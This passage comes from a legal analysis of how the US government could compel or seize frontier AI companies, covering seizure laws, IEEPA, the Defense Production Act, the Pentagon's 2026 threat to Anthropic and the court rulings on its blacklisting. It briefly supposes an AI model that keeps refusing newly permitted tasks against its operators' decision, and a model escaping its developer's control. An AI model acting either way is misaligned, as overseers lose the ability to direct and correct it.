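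The law does not define imminent war, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess a president on such a question. Ward imagines a crisis over Taiwan in 2027 in which the United States is very close to war but not in one. A president could probably use the Title 10 power then, but not in a year of ordinary rivalry with China. Another surviving law, as published by GovInfo, allows the seizure of factories equipped to build ships or war material for the Navy, so it fits an AI company even less well.

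Section 706 of the Communications Act has the loosest trigger, because the president can invoke its radio provision by proclaiming any national emergency. In 1941 the Justice Department advised that this provision would let the president take over the country's radio stations. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note that the provision also covers "devices", which might include computers and servers, but they think the government is unlikely to use it on AI.

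The statute's wording supports their doubt. Computers emit radio waves as a by-product, but the U.S. Code limits the power to close devices to those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added this language in 1951 to keep enemies from navigating by American signals. The power over wire communication is a better fit because customers reach most models through cables. In a war or under a threat of war, a president might use it to cut a data center's connections. That would give the government some power to stop a model but no clear right to its weights.

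None of these seizure laws clearly covers model weights or an AI service, but the Army's long occupation of Montgomery Ward shows that the government can take and hold a business even when it is doubtful that the statute applies.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, a president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. He may then block, regulate, compel or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents have used the Act more than 70 times, according to a law student's analysis, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026). In 2023 President Biden used it to restrict American investment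 in Chinese companies developing certain AI systems.

An American AI company can't be sure that the foreign-interest requirement would protect it. IEEPA covers "any interest", and the large developers have foreign investors, such as the Japanese firm SoftBank at OpenAI. The company could argue that a shareholder owns part of the company but not its weights. If it had no foreign investors and dealt only with Americans, IEEPA would hardly apply to it.

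When the government blocks property, the owner keeps title but cannot sell, move or use the property without a license. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, in the text published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, lets the president take title only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who he determines took part in them. The Trading with the Enemy Act, an older wartime law also in the U.S. Code, lets the government take title to foreign property more generally, but an American company's model weights are not foreign property.

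IEEPA therefore mainly lets a president block transactions. The government's best argument for a broader power would be that the Act also lets a president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property. The nearest precedent is *Dames & Moore*, which upheld a transfer of Iranian assets. Forcing an American company to hand over its own product because a foreigner owns some of its shares would go far beyond that.

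IEEPA, as codified in the U.S. Code, also exempts the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Federal courts relied on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, according to Del Terzo. An AI company could argue that model weights, or at least the text a model writes, are also information. That argument is untested, and the exemption doesn't cover some items whose export is controlled under other laws.

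### The ruling on emergency tariffs

In February 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared an emergency over illegal drugs and taxed imports from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and taxed imports from nearly every country. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc., et al. v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs.

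Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the government admitted that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. It therefore relied entirely on IEEPA, which never mentions tariffs or duties. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that included the power to tax it. Roberts noted that when Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it says so and adds limits, such as a maximum rate or a required investigation.

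The government also argued that because IEEPA lets a president ban imports, it must allow the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that taxing imports is a different kind of power, not a milder form of banning them, because a tax raises revenue.

All six justices in the majority accepted this reasoning. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in also applying the major questions doctrine, the rule that an agency or president needs clear words from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political importance. The Court had used the doctrine to strike down a pandemic vaccine mandate and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Roberts considered the tariffs more significant than either, and he took it as evidence against the government's reading of IEEPA that no president had read the law this way in half a century. He refused the government's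 request to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine, citing Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies."

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented because he thought that tariffs were a normal way to regulate imports and that IEEPA clearly allowed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the passages on major questions do not bind lower courts because only three justices supported them.

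The doctrine may even have come out weaker. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin points out that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided the case differently without the doctrine. Barrett now treats it as part of ordinary interpretation, which in Levin's view makes her support for it nominal at best.

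The ruling came more than a year after Trump announced the first of the tariffs. Two lower courts had found them unlawful in 2025 but suspended their own decisions during the appeals, and the government collected more than $200 billion in the meantime. After losing, Trump reimposed some tariffs under other laws, which opponents are also challenging. Truman, by comparison, had to give up the steel mills after 55 days. The tariff case supports the view that a government can get much of what it wants before a court stops it. Importers can get their money back, but a court could not easily undo a year of access to a company's weights.

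### How far the ruling protects an AI company

The ruling makes it harder to stretch an old emergency law to cover AI. If the government called model weights "articles", or called a server a radio device, Kagan's group would ask whether people normally use the words that way and whether Congress did so in other laws. Roberts and Gorsuch would add that nobody had used these statutes on software before and that the stakes were enormous. Ward infers from the student-debt case that $50 billion is enough to make a question major, and investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. He also notes that in 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so the government's view of what "articles" means would now carry less weight.

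Roberts, joined by the other five justices in the majority, rejected the argument that a power to ban includes lesser powers. This part of the ruling may help an AI company most. Taking a model is different in kind from banning it, just as taxing imports is different from blocking them. A government that could lawfully forbid a company to export a model could not infer that it may take the weights.

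But the government might do better in a case about AI than it did on tariffs. As Del Terzo reads Gorsuch's opinion, the crucial question is whether the president has any power of his own to act if the statute doesn't authorize it. He had none over tariffs, but in a case about a model with military uses, the government would cite his role as commander in chief. The company could answer that Truman's lawyers made the same argument about steel, which the army also needed, and lost. Kavanaugh and the other two dissenters would probably allow the president more discretion on national security, so the government would need two more votes.

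The ruling matters least where Congress has plainly authorized the government to compel companies. The Selective Service Act lets a president "take immediate possession" of a facility. Because that power is explicit, the parties would argue only about whether the law covers an AI company. Title I of the DPA, which lets the government require a company to accept its orders, is also explicit and covers services. Even IEEPA keeps its powers to block and prohibit. Roberts declined to define the limits of "regulate" and said IEEPA's powers include control of "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". The government's power to stop a model is therefore nearly as strong as before.

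The tariff case suggests that Ward overstates the danger of companies using the major questions doctrine to delay a wartime mobilization through years of litigation. A lawsuit delays the government only if a judge suspends the order while the case continues, and the courts left the tariffs in force. A company that refused to obey while it sued would risk prosecution, since willfully refusing an order under the Selective Service Act is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

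### Paying for a frontier AI company

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, even if the owner's staff keep running the business. In 1943 the government seized the country's coal mines to avert a strike, and the managers stayed on as its agents. The owner of one mine sued over its losses. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the seizure was a real taking and that the government had to cover the losses its orders had caused. The company received $2,241.26, mostly for higher wages that the government had approved.

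A frontier AI company would cost far more than any of the stakes Press describes. OpenAI's 2025 valuation was $500 billion. The Pentagon paid $1 billion for the largest of those stakes, in a missile business, possibly from an industrial fund that received a little over $8 billion from Congress in 2025. The DPA fund can carry over no more than $750 million from one year to the next, according to Nicastro. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, so a president who wanted to buy a leading AI company would have to ask Congress for the money.

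A temporary seizure would be cheaper, since the Selective Service Act and Title 10 require the government to pay only a fair rental. But if jhallard is right about how fast models fall behind, a few months' rental could come close to the model's full value. The government would probably owe compensation for copying the weights too, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

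The need for money limits a president less if the president seizes property first and pays later. Under section 706, the president sends Congress a figure to approve, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75 percent and sues for the rest. Congress has also created a permanent fund that pays court judgments against the United States, so a company that won compensation might be paid years later without a new vote. Officials are not supposed to run up large bills that Congress has not approved, but a company that objected on this ground would be trying to recover property the government already held.

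In *Youngstown*, Black doubted whether owners could recover compensation for unlawful takings. Proving that the president lacked authority would help an AI company get its weights back, but it could hurt the company's claim for compensation, because a court may not treat an official's unauthorized act as an act of the government.

### A new law in a crisis

One reply is that Congress could remove most of these limits within days. On March 6, 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed every US bank, citing the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law that hardly seemed to apply. Three days later Congress approved what he had done and extended the law to peacetime emergencies, and he signed the bill the same day. In 2008 Congress took about two weeks to provide $700 billion for failing financial institutions, even though the House rejected the first bill. In 2025 Britain's Parliament took a single day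 to pass a law letting the government take control of British Steel.

Other attempts took longer or, like Truman's in 1952, failed. The first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but Congress did not pass a law forcing a sale or a ban until 2024. The Supreme Court then upheld that law. Congress did not give the Pentagon the authority the White House had requested to buy stakes in companies.

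Lawmakers moved quickest when a collapse was under way and the affected companies wanted help. An AI emergency might look like that if a model had escaped its developer's control or a foreign state had just stolen one. It would look more like 1952 if a healthy company with many customers and investors was fighting the president over how he could use its model. A new statute could supply the legal authority and the money, but the government would still have to pay compensation. Even three days is longer than the 48 hours that Wasil and colleagues allow for securing a dangerous model's weights, so a president would probably act first, as Roosevelt did.

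## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's 2026 threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Act has not allowed seizures since its requisition title lapsed in 1953, but it still lets the president make companies do business with the government. Unlike the surviving seizure laws, it plainly covers services, and most customers use frontier models as a service over the internet. The threat was therefore to command the use of Anthropic's models, and possibly to compel changes, rather than to take the company or its weights.

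### What remains of the Act

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to meet the needs of the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

| Title | What the president may do | Possible use on an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| I, Priorities and allocations | Put government orders first, require companies to accept contracts, distribute goods and services | An order to supply a model to the Pentagon |
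| III, Expansion of productive capacity and supply | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and grants | Money for a secure data center |
| VII, General provisions | Obtain information from businesses, form agreements with industry, block some corporate transactions | Compulsory reports on training |

A company can turn down Title III money, but the sums on offer are growing. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The industry agreements in Title VII are also voluntary. They let competitors plan together for national defense with some protection from antitrust lawsuits, so rival AI companies could use one to warn each other about spies or adopt common security standards. A security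 partnership could grow out of either title without compulsion, but Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I.

### How Title I works

The government most often uses Title I to require suppliers to fill its orders before other customers' orders. An official does this by attaching a priority rating and a delivery date to the order. Defense agencies do so routinely, including for software, under the Commerce Department's Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

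Title I also lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract if he finds it capable of doing so. The allocation power lets him decide who gets goods, services and the use of facilities, and set "such conditions" as he thinks national defense calls for. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. During the Covid pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used these broader powers to redirect vaccines, test kits and other medical supplies.

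The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the act's allocation powers remain largely untested. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents had barely used them since the Korean War. Baker described their broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

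One clause of Title I bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause hardship. The clause covers only control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service presents these findings as a condition for any use of Title I.

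The Pentagon could therefore order access to Claude, Anthropic's frontier model, for its own use without making either finding. It would have to make both findings before deciding which businesses may buy AI chips, a power close to what Hastings-Woodhouse had in mind when she suggested that the Act might let the president monopolize computing power. A president could plausibly call advanced chips scarce, but model weights are harder to describe that way because copying them costs almost nothing.

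A company that receives a priority order normally has to accept it. A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, lets the company refuse if:

- the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform; or
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

The Commerce Department can override these exceptions by directing the company to accept the order. The exceptions would be most useful against an order for model weights. Anthropic sells access to Claude but not copies of its weights, so it could reject an order for a copy as something it doesn't supply. It could also reject an order for a model it had used only in its own research. If Commerce overrode the exceptions, the company would have to argue that the Act itself does not authorize the order.

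Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for Anthropic, but its executives would have to take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The Act protects a company that obeys from damages claims by customers whose work it had to delay.

Under Title I, officials depend on a company's staff to deliver what they have ordered, or on a judge to make the staff do so. Title I does not let officials enter the company and take it themselves.

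### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but only to collect information. His Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used Title VII to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they were protecting the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

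The order gave the government none of the four kinds of control. But a government that knows where a company keeps its weights and how it guards them is better prepared to take them later.

Rozenshtein thinks the precedent set by the reporting rule makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But it does not make every demand on an AI company lawful, since requiring a company to file reports is very different from requiring it to supply a product. Republicans had called even the reporting rule an overreach, and Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive.

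### The demand and the deadline

The Pentagon originally agreed to a contract that included Anthropic's usage policy, which ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum directing that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to drop either limit, having held to both since it began selling to the military.

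At their meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Act would let the government compel the company to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. He gave Amodei three days. The Commerce Department's regulation normally gives a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order.

By then, Anthropic was isolated. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

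Anthropic and the Pentagon did not reach an agreement by Friday. The Pentagon dropped its DPA threat and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. No DPA order to the company has become public. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service reviewed recent uses of the Act, citing examples involving vaccines, medical supplies, munitions, minerals and energy.

Hegseth never issued an order, so nobody knows exactly what it would have required. There are three main possibilities, and the government's legal position gets weaker from one to the next.

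### Faster access to Claude

The Pentagon could have demanded access to the same Claude that other customers use, but ahead of them. This would matter if Anthropic ran short of computing power and had to ration access. The government's legal case would be very strong, because Title I of the act allows priority orders more clearly than anything else, and defense agencies already use them to buy software and computing services.

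Anthropic could have asked for its regular price and offered a later date if it could not meet the one in the order, but it could hardly have refused altogether. Having less computing power left for its other customers would not have been a valid excuse, since a priority order exists to move the government ahead of them.

A priority order for the standard service would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted, because Hegseth's complaint was about the usage policy, and the order would have left that policy in place.

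### Claude without the contractual limits

Hegseth was most likely demanding Claude without the usage policy. Government lawyers would argue this is the same product on different terms, since neither the weights nor the model's abilities would change. The government could issue a priority order on the new terms and have Commerce override any refusal. Or it could rely on the allocation power, under which the president may distribute services "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

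Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service. It does not offer any customer a Claude that may run autonomous weapons, so the government would be ordering a service the company does not provide. Anthropic could also argue that the usage policy is one of its regular terms of sale, which the Pentagon was unwilling to accept. It might add that rationing copper means deciding who gets how much, which is different from rewriting the contract under which a company sells.

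Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote the 2024 study of existing powers over frontier AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage because the allocation clause is so broad. Rozenshtein's view seems right, partly because Anthropic's best exceptions are in a regulation that the Commerce Department can override, while the government's best argument is in the statute.

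The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast importance, would help Anthropic less than it helped the importers in the tariff case. The Act clearly allows some compulsion, and military supply is its central purpose. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was also capped at $200 million, far below the $50 billion that Ward treats as enough to make a question major. The company would have to argue that the question is major because of the political importance of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

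The breadth of the clause could also worry a judge. If the president can set any condition on any service, he could order a law firm to drop its conflict-of-interest rules or a cloud company to stop encrypting its customers' files. To avoid that result, a court could read "conditions" as covering the timing, quantity and destination of supplies but not the uses a seller refuses to support. No court has chosen between these readings.

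Even if the Pentagon had won completely, Claude could have kept refusing some of the newly permitted tasks, as the model does in jhallard's imagined dispute.

### A retrained Claude

An order to retrain Claude would look much more like an order for a new product. Baker notes that the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency both read the Act as allowing the government to force a company to make things it does not ordinarily make. The Act's wording gives this reading some support. The president may require anyone he finds "capable" to accept a contract, and Anthropic is capable of retraining its own model. The Act's definition of services also includes the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining.

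The government could also argue that the Pentagon would be ordering more of a service Anthropic already provides. Since 2025 the company has sold national-security agencies a version of Claude, called Claude Gov, that it trained to refuse less often when handling classified material.

Baker rejects the agencies' broad view. He argues that if Congress had meant to make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly, and it did not. The regulation supports his reading, since it allows a company to refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply. The existence of Claude Gov does not fully rebut this argument, because a company can agree to adapt its product in one respect without offering to adapt it in every other.

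The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed for their work. In the best-known case, after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable a locked iPhone's protections against guessing the passcode. Apple objected and estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In a New York case, another magistrate judge refused the government's request, finding that it wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

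The government would have a better case against Anthropic than it had against Apple. The Apple case relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws, while the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies. But Rozenshtein thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product. The demand on Anthropic would also be larger, because it would have to change how its central product behaves, while Apple was ordered to write a tool for getting around its security.

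The Apple dispute also ended without a definitive ruling, because the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and withdrew its request. Similarly, an agency that only needs a capable model can buy one from another company, but a substitute is harder to find when a single company has the best model.

Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment, which generally bars the government from forcing people to express views they reject. Apple had made a similar argument about writing code. If deciding what a model will and won't output is an editorial choice, an order to remove Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would compel the company to express values it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection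 extends.

The free-speech argument is weaker in this case because the Pentagon wanted Claude for its own use, often in settings closed to the public, so few people would take what the model wrote as Anthropic's opinion. Government lawyers would compare the retraining to an order to build a machine to a customer's specifications. Anthropic could reply that forcing its researchers to instill values they reject violates the First Amendment, no matter who reads the model's output. Scholars disagree about whether training a model is speech at all, and no court has applied the First Amendment to an order like this one.

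Even if the government won on every legal point, it would still need an unwilling company to build a good model. The contract would have to define what the new Claude should do, and a court would have trouble judging whether the researchers had tried hard enough. Since the Act punishes only willful disobedience, prosecutors would have to prove that the company had made a disappointing model on purpose.

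### Fighting an order in court

Bullock expects an AI company that received a formal order to comply under protest, to avoid criminal charges, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. A restraining order stops the government while a judge considers the case, and courts can sometimes grant one within days.

The steel companies failed to get such an order in 1952. If Anthropic had failed too, it might have had to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms for much of the model's useful life.

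But a company would recover more easily from a year under a DPA order than from a year in which the government had physical custody of its model. If the government had access to Claude only as a service, a judge who later ruled for Anthropic could end that access in a day, and the government would not be left with a working copy. No court could undo what the Pentagon had already done with the model, such as surveillance.

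### How much the threat achieved

Baker points out that a power can be useful to the government even when nobody invokes it. Companies sometimes agree to what officials want in consultations because both sides know the government may have the authority. Rozenshtein applied this to Hegseth the day after the threat, arguing that Hegseth only needed to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not to win in court, and that the legal uncertainty may have been partly intentional.

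A power can be more useful to officials when its limits are uncertain. If a judge had ruled that the Act does not cover contractual limits, later secretaries of defense could not have used the threat either. Officials who expected to lose, or who weren't sure, therefore had reason to keep the question out of court.

Anthropic kept its limits despite the threat, and the Pentagon turned to a different law. This is weak evidence against the claim that officials would use their emergency powers if a dispute mattered enough. They had an arguable power and a public deadline, and still issued no order. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, and blacklisting Anthropic let it punish the company without compelling it to do anything. If Anthropic had been the only company with a model the military badly needed, Hegseth might well have carried out his threat.

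The two threats were also hard to combine. Hegseth described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in the same dispute, which implied that its technology was too dangerous for the military to depend on, while a DPA order would have implied that the military could not do without it. Anthropic's lawyers could have cited either claim to challenge the other.

The threat's effect on other companies is harder to determine. Those that had accepted the Pentagon's terms did so before February 24, so the public threat cannot explain their decisions, although they may have known that officials had the option of using the Act. Companies negotiating later knew what had happened to Anthropic. Agreements reached in such talks look voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much control the government gained from the Act without using it.

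Rozenshtein blames the dispute on Congress, which has not set substantive rules for military AI. He argues that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten the company.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five or six years at a time, but recent extensions have been much shorter.

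| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | The Act lapses | None |
| November 12, 2025 | A government funding law revives it | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | The annual defense policy law extends it | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | Another temporary funding law extends it | December 11, 2026 |

The lapse lasted six weeks, until Congress renewed the Act along with funding for federal agencies in *Public Law 119-37* (2025). If Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic had reached the point of threats in October 2025, he would have had no Title I powers to threaten the company with. The provisions on voluntary industry agreements and the review of foreign investments are among the few that never expire, so a security partnership built on a voluntary agreement could have continued through the lapse.

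The latest extension of the Defense Production Act is a single sentence in H.R. 6500, a bill that began as a measure on trade with Africa. The sentence changes the Act's expiration date in the U.S. Code and appears between provisions on food aid and chemical-safety fees. President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

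Congress had not passed another temporary funding law by November 30, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested March 31. A funding law would renew the Defense Production Act only if Congress added a line about it, as it did in September.

Another lapse would probably be short, because presidents of both parties find the Act too useful to give up. In October 2026 Trump invoked it to increase oil production, after formally determining that energy shortfalls endangered national defense (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used an ever-expanding idea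 of national defense to subsidize favored industries. If national defense includes ordinary fuel supplies, a court is unlikely to find that it excludes frontier AI.

The government can also fall back on other laws when the Act lapses. The Act lapsed in October 1990 and was still out of force when the United States went to war with Iraq in January 1991. Days before the fighting began, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that based the military's priority orders on the Selective Service Act and other older laws. These laws would be less useful against an AI company, since the Selective Service Act does not mention services.

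### The bill to limit Title I

The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would extend the DPA to September 2031 and change when the president may use it. Five members from both parties introduced it as H.R. 7688 on February 25, the day after Hegseth's threat, but the bill is long and they had presumably been drafting it for some time. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

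The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill's wording may not achieve that, because it would add the emergency requirement to the existing clause on control of the civilian market, beside the findings about scarcity. Read literally, the bill would still let the Pentagon order Anthropic to provide Claude for the Pentagon's own use when there was no emergency.

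Even on the wider reading, the requirement would not restrain a determined president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Trump declared two in early 2025 to justify his tariffs. A president would still have to show that the order addressed the declared emergency, and a company could at least dispute that in court.

Other changes would help companies a little more. The president could require only what he thinks is "necessary" for national defense, while the Act now allows what is "necessary or appropriate". If the Pentagon could buy similar models from Anthropic's competitors, it would have a harder time arguing that Claude is necessary, though the president would still decide. Government control of the civilian market could last at most a year, with one possible 180-day extension.

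The bill would also bar the government from using Title III to buy shares in a company if that brought its total holding to 15 percent or more. The Pentagon's stake in MP Materials reached 15 percent. The government could invest only in companies that cannot raise money from private investors on reasonable terms, which would exclude most successful AI developers.

Some provisions would give the government more power. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. More importantly, agencies could waive or revise their own regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies. If they counted frontier AI as one, they could waive 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, which contains the clearest grounds an AI company now has for refusing an order.

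## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the court rulings on it

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. The next day, shortly before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

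The ban on commercial activity was potentially the most damaging of these orders. Amazon and Google, whose computers Anthropic depends on, both sell services to the military. If they had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, the Pentagon would have gained something close to the power to shut Claude down for everyone. But the government's lawyers later conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban.

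Agencies began to obey Trump within hours. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Treasury stopped using Claude, State Department officials gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, also removed Anthropic's models from a shared AI platform.

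### Two laws and two designations

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received them the next day. He used two laws with similar purposes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| Risk | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
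| What the Pentagon can bar a supplier from | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Contracts and subcontracts for information technology more generally |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

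Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It had to bring them separately because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

The government's lawyers described the effect of the section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. A contractor could even use Claude, under a general license, to write software for one of the Pentagon's national security systems.

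More than a hundred businesses had already contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The California case

Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on March 26, less than a month after the first posts. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it complied while the case continued. In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and decided to block the measures permanently.

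Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. She found much of the evidence in the officials' own words. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

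Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without going public. Lin thought their history counted against this. Anthropic had kept its two limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top-secret facility clearance. Nobody had recorded a concern about supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

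She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment. An American company with substantial federal business was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk, unless there was real urgency, and the government had not shown any.

The designation would have failed even without the constitutional claims. Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, which a company does not commit by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the result. The government later abandoned Michael's main claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude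 during a military operation.

Anthropic did lose one claim that matters for a takeover, its argument, citing *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop Claude. Lin ruled that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The facts were much less favorable to Anthropic than they had been to the steel companies in 1952, because Truman had taken control of private mills, while Trump was telling his own agencies what to stop using.

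*Youngstown* did help Anthropic get a remedy. The government objected that a court could not issue a declaratory judgment against the president. Lin replied by citing *Youngstown*, in which the steel companies had sued Sawyer rather than Truman. She could likewise block the agencies from carrying out Trump's order without ruling against him personally.

The judge left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else. The government appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal and wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

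### The D.C. Circuit case

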